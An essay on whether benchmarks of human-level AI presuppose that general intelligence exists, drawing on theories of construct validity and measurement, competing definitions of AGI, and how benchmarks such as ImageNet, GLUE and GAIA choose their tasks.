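# Do benchmarks of human-level AI presuppose that artificial general intelligence exists?

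## What benchmarks of human-level ability are, and what the objection to them says

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. Most benchmarks cover fairly narrow tasks, such as translating sentences or finding errors in computer code. A few are meant to show how close a system comes to doing whatever a human can do. A hypothetical or claimed AI system that matches humans across most or all cognitive tasks is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI). Critics in psychology, philosophy and AI research object that these broader tests rest on the disputed assumption that general intelligence, a single capacity behind success at many different tasks, exists for a machine to have.

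### Tasks, scores and constructs

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes a benchmark as a dataset combined with a metric, which a community of researchers adopts as a shared way of comparing methods. The dataset specifies the task, and the metric summarizes a system's performance as a single number. By the 1970s, before AI researchers adopted the idea, the US government was running standard sets of mock programs on rival computers to decide which to buy. In the 1980s, researchers in speech recognition and machine translation adopted a similar arrangement, with public training data, a group of competitors and a referee to score their entries. These tasks were deliberately narrow, and the tests directly measured the ability people wanted, such as transcribing speech.

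Suppose a team builds a benchmark of 100 questions about railway timetables ("Which train must I catch to be in York by nine?"), each with one correct answer. The metric is the percentage of answers that match the key. System A scores 71 and system B scores 88, so B goes to the top of the leaderboard, the public table that ranks systems by score. The team also gives the questions to 50 adults, and their average score of 82 is the human baseline.

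The team can now report that B answered more of these questions correctly than the average person in the group, and nobody could reasonably object. But the team will probably want to claim more, perhaps that B reads timetables better than people do, that it plans better than people do, or that it has moved closer to human intelligence. The score is 88 whichever claim the team makes, but each claim needs more support than the one before it.

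Planning, in this example, is a construct. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) defines a construct as a theoretical attribute that nobody can observe directly. It credits the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl with the related idea of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the construct it claims to measure. Psychologists needed this idea because they had to justify tests of things like personality. AI benchmarks need the same kind of justification, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales, which measure in definite units. B might have scored 88 by planning, but it might also have seen the questions during training, or the questions might require only finding the right row.

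In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for large language models, the systems behind chatbots. One of their examples is GSM8K, which tests multi-step mathematical reasoning (the construct) with grade-school word problems (the task) and scores answers by whether they exactly match the right one (the metric). Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and even that count includes articles that offered only a suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Just under a third compared their results with a human baseline. Most articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.

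More recent evidence comes from scores rather than documentation. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If reasoning and knowledge are separate constructs, two reasoning benchmarks should rank the models more alike than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark do, but often they did not. The rankings on one social bias benchmark were closer to those on the reasoning benchmarks than to those on the other bias benchmarks. The rankings alone do not show whether this is because the labels are poor, the tests share a format, or one broad ability affects many of the scores.

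### Where the term AGI comes from

People have been trying to build a general-purpose thinking machine since at least the General Problem Solver, a program of the late 1950s, but the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is more recent. The physicist Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, while arguing that two coming technologies had military implications far beyond what the Pentagon was planning for. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), quotes his definition: systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can take over wherever an operation would otherwise need a human intelligence. Shane Legg, who later co-wrote that paper, coined the term again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work. He suggested it to the researcher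 Ben Goertzel, who used it as the title of a book.

The book's definition does not mention humans. It requires some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve many kinds of hard problems in many settings, and the ability to learn to solve problems that were unknown to the system when its makers built it. Goertzel still holds that "the human level is an arbitrary point", as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. So the comparison with humans, which Gubrud had included from the start, was optional for some of the people who made the term popular.

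The term "artificial general intelligence" caught on as much because of the state of the field as because of any theory of intelligence. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that researchers around 2000 were frustrated with projects like the chess computer Deep Blue, which mastered only one task. "AGI" was a way to reclaim the field's original goal. Joanna Bryson, who was also working in AI at the time, remembers the term as a put-down of everyone with more limited aims. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* adds that the term stuck because it shifted the focus from imitating humans in conversation to benchmarks of competence across many domains, which would mean that the concept and the benchmarks developed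 together.

### Three definitions in use

Most current definitions of AGI mention humans, and at least three versions are in circulation. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a system that equals or surpasses the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. A second version, common in news reports, is a system that can do any cognitive task a human can do. Burnell and colleagues come close to this version when they describe a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have. The third is in the charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

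These are different targets. A system might draft contracts, keep accounts and write software better than the people now paid to do so, but retain nothing from one week to the next. If enough of the economy consists of jobs like these, the system could satisfy OpenAI's definition. It would fail that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who make long-term memory storage one of ten required components and state that they are defining human-level AI, not "economy-level AI". The second definition is ambiguous, because "a human" could mean a typical person or the best person at each task. Very few people can do research mathematics, for example, so whether the definition requires it depends on which meaning is intended.

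Definitions of AGI also differ on physical work. Hendrycks and colleagues deliberately exclude motor skills, but much economically valuable work involves lifting, driving or repairing things. According to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. If so, the definition of AGI has been shaped partly by what was hard to build.

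The choice of definition has practical consequences. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, told Scientific American that nobody could write a regulation to fit all the definitions of AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, announced in a post that AGI had arrived (reproduced in Times of Oman, *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached it (Fried, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). In the reported remarks, neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test that others could use to check his claim.

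### The objection

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, states the objection this way: "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural." She argues that different problems call for different abilities, and that some of these abilities conflict. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, and partly for that reason they are poor long-term planners. If gaining one ability can mean losing another, it is unclear what it would mean to have more intelligence in general.

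The objection to these benchmarks is that a test for general intelligence makes sense only if general intelligence exists. Critics question the assumption that it is a real capacity which humans have and machines could have too. Benchmark designers can accept that assumption without assuming that anyone has built an AGI, just as people who use a pregnancy test rely on pregnancy being a real condition that the test responds to, without assuming that the person taking it is pregnant. An AGI benchmark can also give a negative result: Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5, a leading model of 2025, a score of 57% on a scale where 100% signifies AGI. They openly accept the human half of the assumption, calling humans "the only existing example of general intelligence", though they add that human cognition consists of many distinct abilities.

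Scores can come out the same each time without there being a real capacity that explains them. Someone could add up people's results in chess, swimming and baking, rank them by the total and give the total a name. The ranking could be repeatable, and it might even be useful for picking a team for a competition in all three, but it would not follow that the winners have a single capacity that explains their success. Critics suspect that "general intelligence" is a name of this sort. The usual reply is that human test scores are different, since people who do well on one kind of cognitive test tend to do well on others. Both sides generally accept this pattern but disagree about its cause.

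Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, give the objection a more careful form by separating three assumptions behind intelligence tests for AI:

- **Generality:** a system should do well across a broad range of tasks.
- **Stability:** some fixed set of tasks can represent the ability in question.
- **Realism:** intelligence is a real property that produces good performance, and not just a summary of it.

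They argue that only generality survives scrutiny and that evaluation needs nothing else. Part of their evidence is that models with high scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, are not reliably the ones people prefer in side-by-side comparisons. This is evidence against treating the puzzles as a measure of all-round competence, but it is weaker evidence against realism, since a test can measure a real capacity badly. Separating generality from realism is useful however strong the evidence is, because it allows a critic to reject general intelligence and still want benchmarks with a wide range of tasks.

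A related complaint often accompanies this one. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) argues that a benchmark can establish whether a system produces correct answers, but not whether it used general intelligence to produce them, because there are many other ways to reach a correct answer. Someone who makes this complaint can believe that general intelligence exists and doubt only that benchmarks can detect it. Better-designed tests might partly address that doubt, but no improvement in test design would satisfy Gopnik, who thinks general intelligence does not exist.

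Benchmark designers differ in how much they claim about the abilities behind a system's performance. Burnell and colleagues describe what a system can accomplish without taking a position on how it does so, while Hendrycks and colleagues want to know whether AI systems have the same underlying abilities as people. The objection has much less force against Burnell and colleagues' approach, at least until someone treats the results as proof of a general capacity.

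### Four steps from tasks to a conclusion

Whether a particular benchmark presupposes general intelligence therefore depends on how its designers and users choose tasks, choose a human baseline, combine the scores and draw a conclusion. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that the first three steps leave "human-level" without a definite meaning, because there is no standard distribution of tasks, no well-defined human to compare with and no agreed way of adding abilities together.

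The choice of tasks comes first because nobody can test everything. The 100 timetable questions represent all the questions travellers might ask about trains, which is a large but imaginable set. A benchmark of human-level ability has to represent everything people can do with their minds, and it is far from obvious what that set contains or how to sample it fairly.

The team also has to choose which humans to compare the system with. System B scored 88, above the average of 82 among 50 ordinary adults. If the team had recruited railway clerks instead, the average might have been 96, and System B's score would have fallen short of human level.

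Combining scores raises a further problem. Suppose the team adds a test of summarising news articles and a test of mental arithmetic, and the 50 adults average 82 on each of these as well. System C scores 95, 95 and 20 on the three tests, and system D scores 70 on all of them, so both average 70. C ranks higher if the team counts the tests on which each system beats the human average (two for C, none for D), and D ranks higher if the team compares their weakest scores. Hendrycks and colleagues weight their ten components equally and add them up. Burnell and colleagues keep a separate result for each ability and compare the whole profile with the human sample.

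General intelligence can enter at the conclusion, even if the earlier steps did not involve it. "C scored above these adults on two tests out of three" reports the results. "C is more capable than most adults" extends them to tasks that nobody tested, and "C has general intelligence" is a proposed explanation of them. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats good benchmark performance as probably necessary, but not sufficient, to support a claim that AGI is present.

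## What a test assumes about the thing it tests

Critics say benchmarks of human-level AI presuppose general intelligence. Whether they are right depends on what "presuppose" means and which claim about general intelligence they have in mind.

### Presupposition

The philosopher P. F. Strawson defined one statement as presupposing another if the second has to be true for the first to be either true or false, a definition that the logician Jacek Malinowski quotes and analyses. Rumfitt's *Presupposition* (1998) gives the example "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that Kepler existed. If he did not exist, neither that statement nor "Kepler died happy" is true.

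A test presupposes whatever must hold for both a pass and a fail to make sense, just as a statement presupposes whatever must hold for it to be either true or false. The same goes for rankings. Suppose some early chemists rank materials by how much they contain of phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off. "Charcoal contains more phlogiston than iron" and "iron contains more phlogiston than charcoal" are both wrong because phlogiston does not exist. The ranking presupposes that it does, so reordering the materials would not fix the ranking.

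A false presupposition does not always ruin a statement. PhilPapers' *presuppositional account of descriptions* gives two examples about a king who does not exist. It is hard to say whether "The King of France is bald" is true or false, but "The King of France is sitting in that chair" seems plainly false, presumably because anyone can look at the chair. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, goes further and argues that people routinely communicate successfully despite false presuppositions. A benchmark result can likewise remain true when the claim based on it presupposes something false. Someone might say that system B has more general intelligence than system A because it answered 17 more of the timetable questions, and that 17-question difference would remain even if there were no such thing as general intelligence.

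### Five readings of the objection

The objection could be that benchmarks of human-level AI presuppose any of these:

- AGI exists now.
- AGI is possible.
- Humans have general intelligence.
- There is one attribute by which people can rank AI systems.
- There are only tasks, and a benchmark can sample their range.

A benchmark does not presuppose that AGI exists now, because a result is still valid if the system tested falls short of AGI, as GPT-5 did. Timekeepers could likewise check whether runners had run a mile in under four minutes long before Roger Bannister did it in 1954.

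A benchmark does not presuppose that AGI is possible either. Engineers can test whether a machine will run forever without fuel, even though every machine will fail. Scores can rise even if no machine could ever reach 100%, but calling the rise progress towards AGI makes sense only if AGI is possible. AGI might also be "impossible" in the sense that the term has no definite meaning, and then neither a pass nor a fail would mean anything. Designers can avoid this problem, at least for their own benchmark, by listing its tasks and stating a passing score.

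Whether a benchmark presupposes that humans have general intelligence depends on how it defines AGI. If AGI means matching well-educated adults on a list of tasks, the designers need only the adults' scores. A system could match those scores or fall short even if the adults relied on many unrelated skills. If AGI means having the same general intelligence that humans have, the benchmark presupposes that humans have it. Otherwise, it would be confused to say that a system has or lacks what humans have.

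People assume a single attribute when they take a higher total score to mean that a system is more intelligent, which implies that it has more of something than the systems ranked below it. Sorting systems by total score doesn't require any assumption about why the totals differ.

The assumption about sampling is the weakest and the hardest to do without. Someone who rejects general intelligence altogether still needs this assumption to say that B is good at reading timetables, because that claim covers questions that were not among the 100. They can avoid it only by reporting the results on those 100 questions and claiming nothing more.

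### Borsboom's two conditions

The best argument that some benchmarks presuppose a real attribute comes from psychology. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) propose that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the results. Bathroom scales, for example, measure weight because heavier people push the pointer further round. Borsboom gives the full reasoning in his dissertation, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Nobody can measure something that does not exist, and if it exists but doesn't affect the results, the test measures something else or nothing.

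On this account, a benchmark measures general intelligence only if general intelligence exists and having more of it causes systems to score higher. A designer who says "our benchmark measures general intelligence" therefore implies that general intelligence exists, whether or not they meant to take a side in that dispute.

Borsboom insists on causes because correlations are easy to find. The loudness of thunder and the brightness of lightning are correlated, since both depend on the strength and distance of the discharge, but a device that measures one doesn't measure the other. Height and weight have a correlation of about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales don't measure height. AI benchmarks have a similar problem. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), the statistical models that social scientists use to find abilities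 behind test scores tend to produce one dominant factor when applied to language models, and this factor appears to be a proxy for model size. Benchmarks might therefore rank systems by a single attribute other than intelligence.

Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their IQ scores, not that John's intelligence causes John's score. He thinks the statement that such differences exist would get no more than "a faint smile". The equivalent statement about AI systems is more contentious. Everyone agrees that some systems are more able than others, but critics ask whether these are differences in one thing or in many.

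Borsboom also separates validity, which a test either has or lacks, from validation, which is the work of finding out whether a test is valid. He wants psychologists to be free to suspect that IQ tests measure intelligence before they have a worked-out theory of it. Benchmark designers can likewise treat the existence of general intelligence as a hypothesis, run the benchmark, and see whether the results fit. They are committed to its existence only once they claim that the benchmark measures it.

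The argument also does not show that general intelligence is unreal. Stone (2022), in *A Defense and Definition of Construct Validity in Psychology*, distinguishes the validity of a measure from the legitimacy of the construct it is meant to measure. Gopnik's objection is about legitimacy, but if she is right, then on Borsboom's conditions no test of general intelligence can be valid.

Designers can avoid assuming that their test measures a real attribute by treating its total score as an index. Borsboom's example is socioeconomic status, which researchers often calculate from a person's salary, education and neighbourhood. He says that they are constructing this quantity rather than measuring it, so the choice of components is a matter of convention and usefulness. An AGI score could be constructed in the same way. However, an index cannot be used to explain its own components. It would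 be circular to say that a system is good at mathematics because its AGI score is high if the mathematics result is part of that score.

### Justifying a use of the scores

Borsboom was arguing against the dominant view in educational testing, which comes from Samuel Messick and Michael Kane. They hold that validity belongs to the conclusions people draw from test scores and the ways people use the scores. Hathcoat (2013), in *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment*, compares the two positions with an example of 20 questions about statistical hypothesis testing. A teacher who uses the answers as marks for a course needs to check that the questions match what the course covered, but one who takes them as a sign of aptitude for statistics needs much stronger evidence. Someone who uses test scores only to predict later performance need not decide whether any hidden attribute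 exists.

Much AI evaluation fits this description. A company that wants a model to answer customers' emails can use a benchmark to choose one, and the benchmark is good enough if the models that score well on it also handle the emails well. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) says that benchmarking in general has pragmatic goals like this, whereas psychologists design their tests to estimate hidden traits.

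Borsboom thinks Messick and Kane's view makes validity too easy to achieve. He imagines a test whose only instruction is to write down a number between 70 and 130, and interprets the results as measuring nothing. The evidence for this interpretation is excellent, so on their view it is highly valid, although the test is useless. *The End of Construct Validity*, a later paper by Borsboom and others, adds that on their view interpretations of phlogiston measurements would have been valid in the 17th century and become invalid once the theory collapsed.

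The company with the emails does not have to worry about either problem, but it is not concluding that any model has general intelligence. That conclusion is about an attribute, and Kane's approach, much like Borsboom's, would require evidence that the attribute exists. On Messick and Kane's view, therefore, many uses of benchmarks do not presuppose that the attribute exists, but the most ambitious use, concluding that a model has general intelligence, still does.

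Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced construct validity, tried to give words like "intelligence" a meaning without assuming that they name anything real. They defined a construct by its relations to other constructs, which together form what they called a nomological network. In Borsboom's example, a theory holds that intelligence is positively related to general knowledge and negatively related to criminal behaviour. If IQ scores correlate at 0.5 with scores on a knowledge test and at −0.4 with months spent in prison, the results match the theory, and on this account that makes the test valid. Borsboom objects that far too many attributes would fit the same description.

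*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) argues that this is nevertheless the best account for language models. Borsboom's conditions require an inner cause, and researchers who look inside models have mostly found mechanisms for narrow tasks, such as recalling where Paris is or adding numbers, and not for anything as broad as reasoning. Freiesleben also answers the objection that the webs are too thin. Psychologists struggle to give the same people dozens of tests, but researchers can easily run another benchmark on the same model, so they could build much richer webs for models than for people.

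A richer web would rule out more of the wrong candidates, but it might still be wrong, because Freiesleben proposes to start from theories of human abilities and accepts that reasoning may be connected to other abilities differently in machines. A web also gives "general intelligence" a meaning without establishing whether general intelligence makes systems perform well, which is what many people want to know.

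### Letting the test define the quantity

A more radical reply is operationalism, which the physicist Percy Bridgman put forward in 1927. He held that a concept "is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism*, 2009). On this view, general intelligence is whatever a given benchmark measures, so there is no further question about whether it exists.

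The problem with operationalism is that every test defines its own quantity. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh call this "the price of operationalism": every test is valid, but only for itself. Suppose a system scores 90% on one AGI benchmark and 30% on another. An operationalist cannot say that the results conflict, because the benchmarks measure different things with the same name. Nor can the designers of either benchmark call a revised version a better test of general intelligence, since it would define something new. When a system passes a test, people tend to say that it still isn't generally intelligent, but an operationalist could not say that either.

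The philosopher Hasok Chang, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, describes a more promising model in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), his book on the history of temperature. People started with the feeling of hot and cold. They built simple instruments in which air or liquid expanded as it got warmer, and they trusted these because they mostly agreed with the feeling. The instruments turned out to be steadier than the feeling, so people began to use them to correct it. For example, a deep cellar feels warm in winter and cool in summer, though its temperature hardly changes. Freezing and boiling water then gave them two fixed points and a scale of numbers. Thermometers with different fluids disagreed between those points, and in the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault began testing which kinds at least agreed with others of their own kind. Lord Kelvin's definition of temperature,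 which does not depend on any particular fluid, came into use only after that.

Nobody in this story had to know what temperature was before starting to measure it. Designers of AGI benchmarks could say that their tests are like the first crude instruments, and that the tests and the concept of AGI will improve together. I think this is about the best reply they have to Borsboom.

It still assumes that the attribute is real, but it lets later results support or undermine that assumption. Chemists once made a similar assumption about phlogiston, and later results undermined it.

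People came to trust thermometers because different thermometers began to agree. Benchmarks have done less well so far. Desai and colleagues compared them and found that a benchmark's label was a poor guide to which others it would agree with. This counts more against narrower constructs such as reasoning than against general intelligence, because general intelligence could itself make benchmarks with different labels agree.

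### Generality without realism

Dhar and colleagues think evaluators don't need to make this assumption. They separate generality, stability and realism, and give each a formula. In slightly simplified notation, f(M, t) is the score of model M on task t, from 0 to 1. Q is the task environment, which is the set of possible tasks and how likely each one is. E is the average over tasks in Q, weighted by likelihood.

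| Assumption | Score for model M | What the score takes for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Generality | E[f(M, t)] | A task environment Q to average over |
| Stability | F[f(M, t) for each t in S] | A fixed set of tasks S that goes on representing the ability, and a rule F for combining the scores |
| Realism | E[g(t, I(M))] | An inner property of the model, I(M), and a rule g for each task that turns this property into a score |

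System C from the earlier example scored 0.95 on timetables, 0.95 on summaries and 0.20 on mental arithmetic. If the three tasks are equally likely to come up, its generality is 0.70, the same as that of system D, which scored 0.70 on each.

When the realist assumption is true, g(t, I(M)) equals f(M, t), so the realism formula and the generality formula give the same number and differ only in the explanation attached to it. Anyone can therefore calculate the average without believing anything about where the scores came from, which establishes part of Dhar and colleagues' case.

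But the formula for realism is too permissive, because I(M) can be a list of numbers of any length and g can be a different rule for each task. For system C, let I(M) be the list 0.95, 0.95, 0.20, and let the rule for each task pick out the matching number. The formula then holds, although C has three separate skills and no general one. People who believe in general intelligence mean something stricter, such as a single quantity that raises scores on all kinds of tasks as it increases.

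### Three engineers and three sports

To show that generality does not depend on the other two assumptions, Dhar and colleagues imagine three engineers who each design a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. The generality engineer trains a robot for all three sports, and some of what it learns in one carries over to another. The stability engineer decides beforehand that only handball and badminton matter, and builds a robot that fails at polo. The realism engineer looks for an "athletic intelligence" that would produce success in all three, and fails because the sports make incompatible demands that no finite I(M) can capture.

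Dhar and colleagues stipulate these outcomes, which don't follow from the set-up. The stability engineer loses because polo is missing from the list. If polo were added and the scores were combined by a plain average, this engineer would be aiming at the same thing as the generality engineer, whose task environment is also a list of three sports known in advance. A list of three numbers, one for each sport, would satisfy the realism engineer's formula. The generality engineer's robot, whose learning "transfers flexibly across all tasks", is what a believer in athletic intelligence would hope to see.

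So the example of the robots assumes the conclusion. Generality does not logically require stability or realism, but this follows from the definitions alone.

Dhar and colleagues also claim that generality is all that evaluation needs. They say an evaluator only has to specify a sample of tasks that is diverse and representative at the time, and can change it as the uses of AI change. That is an advantage over a fixed set. But the sample has to be representative of something, which here is Q. If mental arithmetic makes up half of what comes up and the other two tasks a quarter each, system C's generality drops from 0.70 to 0.575 while D's stays the same, even though neither system has changed. Someone has to decide what belongs in Q and how much each task counts, because the formula doesn't determine either.

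They offer a mathematical argument for testing on many tasks: averaging over n independent tasks cuts the error of the estimate by a factor of about √n, so 100 tasks would give a tenth of the error of one. The general idea is sound, but the derivation has a gap. It correctly splits the error into two parts, one that shrinks as the evaluator asks more questions within each task and one that shrinks only as the evaluator adds tasks. The final formula leaves out the second part, so it makes the estimate look too precise whenever a model's scores differ from task to task. For example, a thousand questions about timetables would measure a model's ability with timetables precisely but reveal little about its average over everything else. The argument also assumes that evaluators draw their tasks at random from Q, which they can hardly do if nobody knows what Q contains.

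They also cast doubt on the average themselves, pointing out that two models can have the same average when one fails only trivial tasks and the other only the hardest. They turn to a measure based on how success falls as difficulty rises. This may well be an improvement, but it means the average in their definition of generality is not enough by itself.

### What the comparison with LMArena establishes

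Dhar and colleagues use a set of charts to report a mismatch between models' scores on two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles and people's preferences, taken from LMArena, a public ranking of models. The order of the models also changes in charts for science questions, programming, and picking out names and other items from text. They call the correlation limited but do not give a figure for it.

The charts are a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC-AGI score. But the rankings could differ even if the puzzles measured general intelligence well, partly because people may prefer an answer for its tone or length, which may have little to do with intelligence. The rankings could also differ for a statistical reason, which Borsboom illustrates with a set of rods that are all the same length. A metre stick measures each rod perfectly, yet the rods' lengths don't correlate with the readings,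 because the lengths don't vary. Similarly, if the models in a comparison are close in ability, two good tests of that ability could easily rank them differently. A strong correlation would not have shown that the puzzles measure general intelligence either, because two different things can be strongly correlated, as thunder and lightning are.

The charts also don't show whether a generality score would have predicted people's preferences more accurately than the puzzles did, because Dhar and colleagues do not calculate one for any model.

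### What realism is for

Dhar and colleagues allow that intelligence may exist but argue that it adds nothing useful to evaluation, because overlap between tasks could explain why a model that does well on some also does well on others. They underrate the value of a common cause for predicting how a model will do on new tasks. Suppose system D has done fairly well on timetables, summaries and arithmetic, and someone wants to know whether it could plan a wedding. Those results give some reason to expect that it could if a single capacity produced all three, but almost none if D has three unrelated skills.

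Dhar and colleagues could reply that a record of which scores usually go together would serve just as well. That is true only while the pattern lasts. If a developer trained a model on thousands of puzzles like those in ARC-AGI, its puzzle score could rise while its other scores stayed the same. Someone would have a reason to expect this if they had a view about what normally causes high puzzle scores, but not if they had only the record. This doesn't show that realism is true, but it does mean that giving up realism takes away a reason to expect such changes.

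Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, suggests that benchmark designers usually treat their questions as a sample that covers every side of an ability, which is why benchmarks are so long. But an ability such as mathematical reasoning can appear in infinitely many situations, so nobody can prove that a set of questions, however large, represents all of it. For this reason, psychologists turned to tests whose results are caused by the attribute being measured. Such a test can be short, because its questions only have to be sensitive to the attribute, not cover everything it affects. Designers who reject the idea of general intelligence cannot rely on this kind of test, so everything they say about a system's overall ability depends on how well they have chosen their tasks.

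## Choosing tasks to stand for everything a human can do

Designers of benchmarks of human-level ability must choose a few hundred or a few thousand tasks to represent everything a person can do. Opinion pollsters have a similar problem. They can't question every voter, so they question people picked at random from a list of voters, such as an electoral register. Statisticians call this list a sampling frame. A poll can go wrong because the people questioned happen to be unusual, which becomes less likely as the pollster questions more of them. It can also go wrong because the register leaves out people who would have answered differently, and questioning more people from the same register doesn't fix that.

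The team with the timetable benchmark could build a good frame by listing every station, train and common sort of question, then have a computer pick 100 combinations. No such list exists for human abilities, and it is hard to say what it would contain. Cooking could count as one task or as thousands, and people keep inventing new tasks, such as repairing websites. Designers therefore replace the domain with something they can list, or with whatever tasks they can find. They also need tasks that a system can finish in a reasonable time and that somebody can mark right or wrong. Those requirements exclude much of what people do with their minds, such as comforting a friend or bringing up a child.

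### The museum of everything

Raji and colleagues take the title of their paper from a 1974 Sesame Street book, in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms include one for things you find on a wall, one for carrots and a "Tall Hall". When Grover thinks he has seen it all, he comes to a door labelled "Everything Else", opens it and finds himself outdoors.

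Raji and colleagues think that benchmarks of general ability have the same flaw as the museum. Particular people assemble each dataset at a particular time from particular material, so a high score cannot show that a system sees or understands language in general. They set AGI aside to address what they call a "logically prior" issue, whether researchers can claim generality even for one kind of ability, such as vision. If they are right about vision, generality is even harder to claim for an AGI benchmark, which has to cover vision, language and much else.

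ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, is one of their two main cases. Its creators said it had "the most comprehensive and diverse coverage of the image world", and other researchers have cited rising scores on it as a sign of progress towards general-purpose AI. The creators took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that other people built for another purpose. They used twelve of WordNet's branches, including birds, furniture and fruit, and the resulting categories included individual dog breeds and "New Zealand beach". In the 2011 version, 45% of the photographs came from the United States, 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Other researchers found that image searches in Hindi would have produced very different pictures, even of weddings and spices.

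The other case is GLUE, short for General Language Understanding Evaluation. Its creators informally asked colleagues for proposals and received 30. They eliminated many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats and "insufficient headroom", meaning existing systems already did too well. The eight or nine tasks that remained all involved classifying single English sentences or pairs of sentences. None covered pragmatics, or what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Models overtook the human scores within a year. A harder successor, SuperGLUE, had eight tasks. When a Microsoft model beat the human score on it in 2021, the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

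GLUE also mixed knowledge of English with knowledge of the world. Raji and colleagues point out that knowledge of English is fairly self-contained, so one could imagine testing it thoroughly, but knowledge of the world has no obvious limit. A system might parse "She put the ice cream in the oven" perfectly and still not know why it is odd. Even a test of one ability can therefore end up requiring knowledge of any subject.

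Raji and colleagues make two arguments here, but the one about finite datasets would also rule out opinion polls. A poll of 1,000 voters can reveal a lot about millions of people if the pollster chose the voters at random from a good register. The museum's problem is that no register of everything exists, so somebody simply chose what to display, including carrots.

Their other argument, that designers pick tasks for convenience, is much stronger. It is hard to say what GLUE's tasks are a sample of, beyond problems that some language researchers found interesting and could legally distribute. Raji and colleagues would expect the designers of a real test of general ability to choose tasks systematically or from a theory of the abilities involved. Some later designers have started from psychologists' lists of mental abilities. Raji and colleagues, however, advise giving up on general benchmarks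 instead of "adding more rooms". They would keep benchmarks for concrete tasks and study broader abilities in other ways, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components one at a time.

### Paid jobs

One way to avoid an arbitrary choice of tasks is to use a list that already exists. In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, proposed an "employment test". Under his rule, quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024), AI programs pass if they can do "the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", and the fraction of those jobs that machines can do acceptably measures progress. The sample jobs on his lecture slides include receptionist, computer programmer and housekeeping cleaner. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *What is AGI?* (2013) describes the employment test as more demanding than requiring a robot to earn a university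 degree.

Governments keep detailed lists of occupations, so the employment test has something close to a sampling frame. The frame leaves out whatever people do without pay, including most care of children and elderly relatives. The score also depends on how finely the list divides work. If a list has ten jobs and machines can do only accounting, the score is 10%. If the next edition replaces "accountant" with "auditor", "tax adviser" and "bookkeeper", and machines can do all three, the score rises to three out of twelve, or 25%, without any change in the machines. Counting workers instead of job titles would solve this problem, but it would give a job more weight simply because more people do it.

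Using jobs also assumes that machines will do the work in roughly the way people do it now. Ernest Davis, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, observes that a new technology often changes the whole process it becomes part of. A machine might therefore make a job unnecessary without being able to do it.

### Everyday questions

For *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) wrote 466 questions that someone might give an assistant. Most require looking things up and combining the results. One of the easier questions is how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial on acne, according to a US government website. A harder one comes with a photograph of a pint of ice cream and requires working out how far its butterfat content is from the federal standard given on Wikipedia. People took about 6 to 17 minutes per question, depending on the difficulty, and got 92% right. GPT-4,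 then a leading model, got 15% right with plugins.

Most benchmark designers at the time were looking for tasks that were harder for people. Mialon and colleagues looked for easier ones because models were already doing well on questions about law and chemistry but failing at simple errands with several steps. They argue that the arrival of AGI "hinges on" whether a system can be as robust as the average person on questions like theirs. Systems have improved a great deal since then, and the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 64.8% on the 165 public questions.

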